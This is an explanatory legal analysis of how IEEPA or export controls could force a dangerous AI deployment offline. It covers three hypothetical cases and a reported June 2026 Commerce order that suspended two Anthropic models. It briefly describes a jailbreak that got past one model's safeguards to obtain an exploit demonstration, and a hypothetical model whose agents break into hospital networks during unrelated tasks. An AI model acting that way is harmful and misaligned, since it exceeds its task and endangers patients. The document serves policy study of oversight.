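# Drafting an IEEPA order to stop a dangerous AI deployment in an acute crisis

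## What IEEPA allows, and three test cases

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 United States law, lets the president restrict dealings in property in which foreign countries or their nationals have a stake, once the president has declared a national emergency. Most American economic sanctions rest on it. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under it by January 2024. Of those, 39 were still in effect, the oldest from 1979, when Iran took American embassy staff hostage. Congress wrote IEEPA to limit the powers presidents held under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which since the 1930s had given them sweeping peacetime authority over domestic as well as international transactions.

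Lawyers who study artificial intelligence have become interested in IEEPA because it is already law and a president can use it quickly. An AI model runs on chips and servers ("compute"), and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files on those machines. All of that is arguably property, and people hold contracts over it and pay for it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* placed IEEPA among the more promising existing powers over the most capable models. The memo concluded that existing law could not supply a complete standing system for tracking and licensing AI, but stopping a single model in a crisis is a much smaller task.

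### The text of the act

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, at section 1701 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must declare a national emergency about it. The president may then use the act's powers only against that threat, and so cannot base an order about a chatbot on an emergency declared over hostages in Tehran.

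In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court paraphrased the foreign-source condition slightly more strictly than the statute words it, describing the threat as one originating "primarily" abroad. The statute's phrase is "substantial part", which sets a lower bar. Opponents of an AI order would still quote the paraphrase, but the statute's wording should prevail because the Court was only summarizing the act before turning to a different question.

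The main power is in section 1702(a)(1)(B), which lets the president investigate, block while an investigation is pending, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain dealings in property. The dealings covered by these nine verbs, as the Supreme Court counts them, include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing, exporting or "dealing in" property, exercising any right over it, and any transaction involving it. The power is limited to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and either the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction.

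Several of these words suit a shutdown fairly well. "Use" can cover running a model on a server. "Direct" and "compel" are the only verbs that plainly cover ordering someone to act, such as by disconnecting a set of machines, since most of the others stop or undo things. In 2001, Congress added the phrase about blocking property during an investigation, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. It lets the government freeze property while it is still establishing the facts, which matters when a crisis is only a few hours old.

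The clause gives the president no power over property, however dangerous, unless a foreign country or national has an interest in it. Congress set no minimum size for that interest, and the word "any" appears three times in the phrase. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most IEEPA sanctions, also reads "property" broadly. Its usual definition includes intangible assets and "present, future, or contingent" interests, so model weights probably qualify.

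Some neighbouring provisions matter to anyone drafting an order:

- The president may confiscate foreign property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack. George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi state funds. In any other emergency the owner keeps title, so an AI order could freeze a company's weights but could not hand them to the government.
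- The president may demand records and sworn reports about covered transactions. Officials could use this to obtain server logs and customer contracts.
- Nobody is liable in court for what they do in good faith to comply. A cloud company that cuts off a paying customer at two in the morning would ordinarily worry about a lawsuit for breach of contract, and this provision gives it a defence.

Section 1702(b) then removes four subjects from the president's reach. The president may not regulate or prohibit them "directly or indirectly":

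- personal communications, by post, telephone or otherwise, that transfer nothing of value;
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve human suffering, unless the president finds that the donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency, that someone has coerced the donor or recipient, or that they would endanger US forces in or near combat;
- the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format or medium, apart from some exports that other laws control;
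- transactions ordinarily incident to travel.

IEEPA's exemption for information is the one that causes trouble for an AI order, because a file of model weights looks a lot like information in a digital format.

Section 1705 makes it unlawful to violate an order, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else's violation. Its maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and agencies raise the dollar figure for inflation. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set it at $377,700 from January 15, 2025. That figure still applies. A government shutdown left no consumer price data for October 2025, so Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

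For a large AI company, the more serious part of the civil penalty formula is the one that allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value. If a cloud provider sold $40 million of compute in breach of an order, it could face a civil penalty of up to $80 million for that transaction. A person who willfully violates an order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Since April 2024, the U.S. Code has allowed the government ten years to bring either kind of case.

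Civil liability can also be strict. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) warns that a US person may owe a penalty even if they didn't know, and had no reason to know, that the dealing was forbidden. The office does consider whether the company had a serious compliance program when it decides how to respond to a violation. A cloud provider that received an unclear order at night would therefore have a strong reason to read it broadly and switch off too much.

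### From a signature to a binding rule

In a typical IEEPA order, the president declares or cites an emergency, states what is forbidden, and delegates presidential powers to a cabinet secretary, who carries out the order. Bush's 2003 order on Iraqi property, for example, authorized the Secretary of the Treasury to act "without further approval", issue rules and redelegate the work, consulting the Attorney General as appropriate. OFAC then writes regulations, generally one part of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations for each sanctions program. It also grants licenses for actions the order would otherwise forbid.

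Treasury usually administers IEEPA programs, but presidents have also assigned IEEPA work to the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *So Out of Luck!* gives the example of the Information and Communications Technology and Services program, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS also administers export controls, so it has staff who already deal with chips and software.

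An emergency order need not wait for detailed regulations, which often follow later. The penalty section covers violations of any "license, order, regulation, or prohibition", so the president's own order can bind people as soon as it takes effect.

An IEEPA order binds mainly Americans. According to OFAC, US citizens and permanent residents must comply wherever they are, as must everyone inside the United States and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies must comply only under certain sanctions programs. Foreigners abroad may not cause or conspire to cause a violation by a US person, but much of a sanctions order's practical effect comes from American banks, suppliers and hosting companies ending their dealings with the target.

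### Freezing a company or forbidding particular dealings

An order can take two quite different shapes, and the choice between them affects almost every later clause.

A blocking order freezes the named person's property. US persons who have any of it, or later receive it, must hold it, and nobody may transfer, withdraw or deal in it without a license. Holders must report it to OFAC within ten business days. The order also covers companies in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has not listed those companies by name.

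An order can instead prohibit US persons from specified dealings with a named person without blocking that person's property. Executive Order 13608, a 2012 order aimed at people who helped others evade sanctions on Iran and Syria, worked this way. OFAC's *What are U.S. persons obligated to do with property of a person* (2012) explains that the property of the people listed was not blocked, but that Americans needed authorization to supply them with goods or services or to buy from them. A bank had to reject a wire transfer involving a listed person's assets, whereas a blocking order would have required it to accept the money and freeze it.

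Blocking an AI company outright is a blunter way to shut down its model than prohibiting specific transactions. A block would freeze the company's payroll and rent along with the model. The company would need a license to pay the engineers who know how to shut the system down safely. A cloud host would have to keep the weights it held, and deleting them would probably count as dealing in blocked property. A list of prohibited transactions could instead forbid supplying compute to the model, giving anyone access to it, and moving its weights, while leaving the company otherwise in business. But the drafter has to think of every dealing that matters, because anything missing from the list stays legal.

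There is some room between the two. OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024) clarified how the office issues orders against specific property, including prohibitions "less than full blocking". An order could therefore target one model and the machines it runs on.

### What the Supreme Court decided in February 2026

The leading case on the limits of IEEPA is about tariffs. In 2025 President Trump used the act to tax imports, citing illicit drugs in one set of orders and the trade deficit in another. Two groups of importers sued, one together with twelve states. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Lower courts had put their rulings against the president on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until that day.

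Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only the parts joined by a majority are binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B, which cover the background, the place of tariffs within Congress's taxing power, and the interpretation of the statute's text. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Parts II-A-2 and III. Part II-A-2 contains the argument from the "major questions doctrine", under which a president needs clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

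The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not include taxing in ordinary use or elsewhere in federal law, and that none of IEEPA's other eight verbs covers raising revenue. The government had argued that a tariff is milder than a ban, so a power to ban imports must include a power to tax them. The Court answered that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers in kind, not degree.

An order to stop a model has a stronger textual basis than the tariffs had, because IEEPA includes the verbs "prevent" and "prohibit". Jackson, writing alone, thought the 1977 committee reports showed that Congress meant to delegate a power to freeze and control foreign property transactions, which is close to what an AI order would do. The tariff ruling is still a reason for drafters to keep to the powers the statute lists. For example, a president who wanted to charge an AI company a fee for every query until it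 fixed a fault would probably find no verb in the statute that authorizes the fee.

One remark in Part II-B will come up in any dispute over an American developer. The Court wrote that each of the nine verbs gives the president a distinct way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The government would cite this to show that IEEPA can reach American companies, and a company with no foreign business would point to the words "engaged in foreign commerce". Six justices joined the remark, but the Court made it while explaining why the act does not authorize tariffs, and the case did not concern which domestic companies the act covers. The majority also declined to mark the outer limits of the power to "regulate … importation". The remark seems a good description of how presidents have used the act, but weaker evidence of whether the act covers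 a borderline case.

### The crisis and the three cases

Suppose an AI model already open to paying customers is found to be breaking into hospital networks. Some users asked it to, but in other cases its agents (copies that carry out long tasks unattended) did so during unrelated work. Investigators tell the operator, the company that runs the model, at six in the evening. The operator's engineers cannot say which safeguard failed. Officials want the model offline by morning, but the operator's managers propose to keep it online while they repair it over the weekend.

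A model is off when nobody is running the weights, no customer can reach the model, and nobody is copying it to machines elsewhere. An IEEPA order can achieve this only indirectly, by making certain dealings illegal for certain people. People at the cloud company or the operator then have to stop the model.

The model and the harm are the same in all three of the following imaginary cases. Only the foreign ties differ.

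| | Case A: foreign operator on US compute | Case B: US developer with foreign ties | Case C: US developer with no foreign ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Company incorporated and based abroad, in a country under no US sanctions | Delaware corporation based in San Francisco | Ohio corporation based in Columbus |
| Owners | Foreign founders and investors hold every share | Americans hold 80 percent, a foreign state investment fund 12 percent, a foreign pension fund 8 percent | Four founders, all US citizens, hold every share; no outside investors or lenders |
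| Staff | 300 foreign nationals, all abroad | 1,550 US citizens and 300 foreign nationals in the United States; 150 foreign nationals in London | 60 US citizens, all in Ohio |
| Customers | 5 million users in 40 countries, a quarter of them in the United States | Businesses and individuals worldwide; 35 percent of revenue comes from abroad | 90 insurers and engineering firms, all American; the company turns away foreign customers |
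| Servers | 20,000 chips in Virginia, rented from a US cloud company | 60,000 chips in Texas, rented from a US cloud company; 10,000 in Ireland that an Irish subsidiary owns | 2,000 chips in one building in Columbus, which the company owns outright |
| Copies of the weights | Virginia, and a backup at the home office | Texas and Ireland | Columbus only |
| Intrusions traced so far | Accounts in 12 countries, including the United States | Half to accounts abroad, half to US accounts | All to US accounts |

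Case A is well within the statute. A foreign company has an interest in the rented servers and in the weights stored on them, and both are in Virginia. The cloud company is a US person and must obey the order. But the order cannot easily stop the operator from restarting the model from the backup at home, on somebody else's chips.

Case B involves several foreign interests, most of them partial. Two foreign funds own a fifth of the shares, foreign customers hold contracts for access, and an Irish subsidiary owns some of the servers. The government would argue that "any interest" covers all of these. The developer would reply that shareholders own shares, not the company's servers in Texas. OFAC's 50 percent rule does not settle this, because it determines when a company is blocked on account of its blocked owners, and neither fund is blocked. The order would bind the Irish subsidiary only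 if it expressly covered foreign subsidiaries. Whether the threat has a foreign source could also be disputed, since Americans built the model in California but half of the known intrusions came through accounts abroad.

In Case C, the hospitals are in just as much trouble as in the other two cases, but the government has very little basis for an IEEPA order. A foreign factory may have made the chips, but the company has paid for them in full and the maker keeps no stake in them. No foreigner owns, finances, staffs or uses the model, and investigators have found no foreign involvement in the intrusions.

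## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The closest the US government has come to such an order was a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, on June 12, 2026. The letter concerned two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer in under five hours, and the department withdrew its demand 18 days later.

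The department used export control law instead of IEEPA. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that carry it out, let the department require a license before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology. Unlike IEEPA, they don't require the president to declare an emergency or a foreigner to have an interest in the property. But they do require an export, and lawyers soon began arguing about whether there was one.

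### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. The model Anthropic shared with selected organizations in April was an earlier Mythos, though the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dated Mythos 5 to that month.

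On June 11 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told officials that his researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy raised it on a call about something else, but a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett, in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

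The next day officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the company declined. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event | Interval from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days before |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials demand by phone that Anthropic take the models down | about 4 hours 20 minutes before |
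| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | about 4 hours 40 minutes after |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government | 11 days after |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 | 14 days after |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | 18 days after |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | 19 days after |

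Accounts of that Friday differ on when a 90-minute deadline began. The Decoder and some law firms counted it from the letter. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials set it in the 1 p.m. phone call, so it would have run out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter came. Herrera and Nolan also put the ultimatum before the letter. This order of events is more likely, because Anthropic took well over 90 minutes to comply with the letter and nobody has reported a penalty for the delay.

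### What the letter required

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular buyers in China.

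Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. This helps explain how the government got from Jassy's call to a binding order in about a day.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence of the letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the EAR, US permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an Anthropic engineer with a green card could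 keep working with the models, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

Lutnick cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a section of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, among them China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters, for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Commerce had never used this power before.

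The first provision doesn't fit the letter's ban well. A risk from Russian or Chinese military intelligence might justify keeping the models from people in those countries, or from intermediaries who might pass them on. But Lutnick's ban covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called a ban that broad unprecedented on such grounds. The letter asserted the risk that the regulation requires but gave Anthropic no specifics.

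The second provision comes with required procedures, and on June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed them. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), cited the interagency process and public notice that section 4817(b)(2) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. The members also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk.

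### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law can apply to conversations inside the United States because of its "deemed export" rule, in 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b). The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a California company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats the designs as exported to India.

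The rule depends on the word "release". A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered whether the government might be treating the weights, the answers, or access to the running model as the export.

The law fits model weights best, since anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff and could not by itself explain cutting off millions of users.

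Customers do receive the models' answers. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, but harmless answers such as recipes would not. To ban every answer, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the letter controlled the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

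The remaining possible basis is access, but BIS's past statements weigh against it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

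Commerce's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through chat, then giving them chat access may count as releasing those abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

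Congress has also acted as if Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote his letter. Commerce therefore had a fair claim to authority over the models' weights but a weak one over their ordinary use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

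The main sentence of the letter lists exports, re-exports and transfers but does not use the word "access", so Anthropic had to decide on a Friday evening whether a chat session was one of them. Facing possible criminal penalties, the company understandably took the broad reading. The models went offline quickly as a result, but the broad reading also gave opponents the argument that the order went beyond the statute, which Legion LegalTech made in its suit.

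### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials believed that the model was dangerous and that its safeguards had failed within days. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

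Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

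Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. On June 12 it described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Its fuller account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

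Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had simply asked the questions that normal defenders would ask.

Anthropic has better evidence than the officials about what this jailbreak unlocked, even though most of it comes from its own tests. Officials gave conclusions without explaining what they thought Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 could not. But an unnamed official told Axios that other models did not match Mythos. That claim is about the model behind the safeguards, so Anthropic's tests of one jailbreak do not refute it.

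The two sides were partly applying different standards. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) contrasts judging a model by whether it adds to what an adversary can already do with judging it only by whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's replications matter a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second. Hoefer thinks the second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every leading model. There is still a serious argument for the second standard, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

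Nobody had reported an attack using the jailbreak. In the imagined crisis the model is already hacking hospitals, so an order that described those attacks would rest on far stronger facts than Lutnick had.

### Reactions and the way back

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed by that Sunday, and nearly 150 by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, that Chinese models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

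The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes blunter criticism from the former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau, who spoke of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight", and from the British MP Al Carns, who complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and the shutdown gave supporters of those measures an example to cite.

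The order also fit awkwardly with the administration's own policy. On June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. It gives officials 60 days to develop classified tests to decide which models the system should cover. It expressly creates no mandatory licensing, yet ten days after Trump signed it, one company needed a license. In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path, which makes that path hard to call voluntary.

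Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington instead of suing. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

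The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 was the less guarded model, but it had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

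On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest. In return, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

### Lessons for drafting an order

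The letter barred only foreigners, but it led to a total shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. A company that could might have kept serving Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect such data, so the same letter might not cause a total shutdown again. In Case B, US accounts are behind half the known intrusions, and a copy of the June letter would leave those accounts connected if the developer could sort its customers by nationality. In Case C, the letter would require nothing, because the company has no foreign customers or staff.

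IEEPA can avoid this problem where it applies. The export rules prohibit transfers abroad or to a foreigner, while an IEEPA order can prohibit any use, by anyone, of property in which a foreigner has an interest. An order in Case A could therefore stop the Virginia servers from running the model for American customers too. The drafter should use the foreign interest to establish authority and then prohibit running the model for anybody.

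Commerce also relied on Anthropic to carry out the shutdown. It addressed the letter to Anthropic alone, although Fable 5 was also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. This worked because Anthropic obeyed. The managers in the imagined crisis want to keep their model online over the weekend and might not obey an order addressed only to them, so the order should bind the cloud company directly.

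The letter also didn't state what would end the ban. It was to last until BIS sent another letter, and officials meanwhile described several different conditions. One told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can build. A fix for one technique and a set of promises ended the ban. An emergency order written overnight can name the official who decides, the body that tests the fix, and a date for review, even though it can't specify the repair for a fault that nobody understands yet.

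The treatment of foreign staff was a mistake. Rozenshtein pointed out three days after the letter that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick took 14 days to exempt them, and only for Mythos 5. Until June 30 they still formally needed a license to work on Fable 5, the model with the faulty safeguards. In Case B, as many as 450 of the developer's 2,000 employees could be in that position. From the moment it takes effect, an order should exempt anyone shutting down or repairing the model, whatever their nationality.

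## Three views on using IEEPA against an AI system

The Commerce Department used export control law to get two models switched off, and many lawyers doubted that the law allowed it. Writers on AI law disagree about whether IEEPA would work better. Some think a president could use it, some think export controls are still the better fit, and others think neither is good enough and Congress has to write a new law. Most were writing about broader questions than how to stop one model overnight, and several only partly commit to the position they set out.

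### The case for IEEPA

IEEPA is attractive in a crisis partly because it is fast and partly because an order can cover money and services. An order could forbid companies from hosting a model, processing its customers' payments or maintaining its servers, all of which the model needs to operate. Harvard Law Review's essay on the June letter is skeptical of IEEPA overall but agrees that in some respects it goes further than export law. The essay notes that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services". The threat of prison also makes it unlikely that a cloud company's lawyers would advise it to delay complying, even for a few days.

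The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) called IEEPA promising in July 2024, when the government was already using the act on cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had relied on it to direct the Commerce Department to make those companies identify their foreign customers. A rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would also have required them to report any dealing with a foreigner that could lead to the training of an advanced model useful for hacking. LawAI noted that the order's use of IEEPA attracted much less controversy than its use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial production. It suggested that a president could go further and, for example, require foreign companies to take certain safety precautions before selling subscriptions to Americans, or require American companies to undergo a safety evaluation before selling them abroad.

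But LawAI was unsure whether the informational materials exemption protects the transfer of model weights overseas, and its suggestion depends on courts reading the exemption narrowly. The memo also ranks existing powers by likely usefulness and puts IEEPA below the Defense Production Act and export controls. Since the memo came out, Trump has revoked Order 14110 (in January 2025), the Supreme Court has ruled out tariffs under IEEPA, and Commerce has used export controls to stop a model. The memo is mainly evidence that careful lawyers found IEEPA plausible in 2024.

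Two progressive groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, went further that year. *The White House*, a chapter of their joint report, proposed that the National Security Council plan for AI emergencies by deciding what would trigger action and which powers the president would use. It suggested exploring the use of IEEPA against "run away or dangerous AI models" that developers had trained or were running on foreign-made chips. The groups suggested that dependence on those chips might satisfy the requirement that the threat come substantially from abroad, even if an American company had built the model for American customers.

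The chip theory is weak. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that leading models run on, so nearly every AI danger would count as foreign, and the foreign-source condition would exclude very little. The theory also addresses only one of the act's two foreign conditions, because a manufacturer that has sold a chip outright normally keeps no interest in it. The groups called their proposals a menu that needed further vetting, so they were suggesting the theory more than defending it. Their advice to plan ahead is much better, because officials who already have a draft order can spend the first evening of a crisis on the facts.

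*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) treats IEEPA as one of several broad presidential powers, along with export law and the government's review of foreign investments. Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer, relies on two orders that already use IEEPA. Trump's Executive Order 13873, from 2019, lets Commerce forbid risky technology transactions with foreign adversaries. Biden's Executive Order 14105, from 2023, led to Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 and restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The rules forbid certain investments in companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance use, or that train a system with more than 10^25 computing operations (10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences).

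This is a useful precedent for a drafter because it shows that an IEEPA program can define AI systems by technical criteria. But it restricts investment in a model's developer, and an order to stop people from running a model would be new. Massey also admits that people can share open-source models without any transaction for the government to forbid, and that existing law leaves a gap where no foreign party is involved. Massey thinks IEEPA is useful but not sufficient, and recommends federal regulation of AI models.

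Trump has also said that existing law is enough. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that he had in mind the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws. Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on the most advanced models.

### The case for export controls

Judging by its conduct, the Commerce Department is the strongest supporter of export controls, which it chose in June. BIS can act at once and without the president, as it did with the June letter. LawAI gives an earlier example from August 26, 2022, when BIS sent the chip company Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a license to send certain chips to China and Russia.

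Export law also covers some services. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.6, Americans need a license to "support" certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence work, and support includes any contract or service that they know may help. LawAI mentions an argument that giving someone access to an AI model could sometimes count. If so, Commerce could avoid the dispute over whether a chat session is an export. But the rule applies only to the listed uses, so it wouldn't help against an ordinary criminal gang using a model to extort hospitals.

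Harvard Law Review's essay compares the two laws and calls IEEPA "even shakier" as a basis for the June letter. It also casts doubt on the authority Commerce claimed, describing "a checkerboard of authority in which no single regime squarely supports the directive". It gives three reasons for ranking IEEPA lower, and they are not equally good.

- IEEPA has the informational materials exemption, and export law has no equivalent in its statute. The export regulations do have an exception for published software and technology, which the essay considers a parallel. But that exception would protect an open model better than weights that a company keeps secret, so this is a real disadvantage of IEEPA.
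- Executive Order 13873, the existing emergency order that seems closest to the subject, is a poor fit. Its purpose is to keep dangerous foreign technology out of the United States, and officials have to decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. This is correct, but it matters only if the president wants to reuse that order. A president can declare a new emergency.
- OFAC has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter. This is also correct, but a president's own order can name one company and bind it at once. The cost is that officials must get the president to sign something.

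The essay also points out that Congress seems to have accepted BIS's deemed export rule by leaving it alone for years. Commerce would have had a simpler option under a rule BIS issued in January 2025, under Biden, which put the weights of certain advanced closed models on its control list. BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, under Trump.

The two laws compare as follows for someone who wants to stop a model:

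| | IEEPA | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | A declared emergency over a threat that comes in substantial part from abroad | For an is-informed letter, a risk that an export will serve a restricted use or user |
| Foreign link | A foreign interest in the property | An export, or a release of technology to a foreign person |
| Who can act | The president, or officials to whom the president delegates the power | BIS |
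| What they can forbid | Using, hosting, paying for or otherwise dealing in the property | Exports, re-exports and transfers, plus support for listed military and weapons uses |
| American customers | An order can cut them off | They keep access if the company can tell them apart from foreigners |
| Exception for information | Information in any format, apart from some exports that other laws control | Published software and technology |

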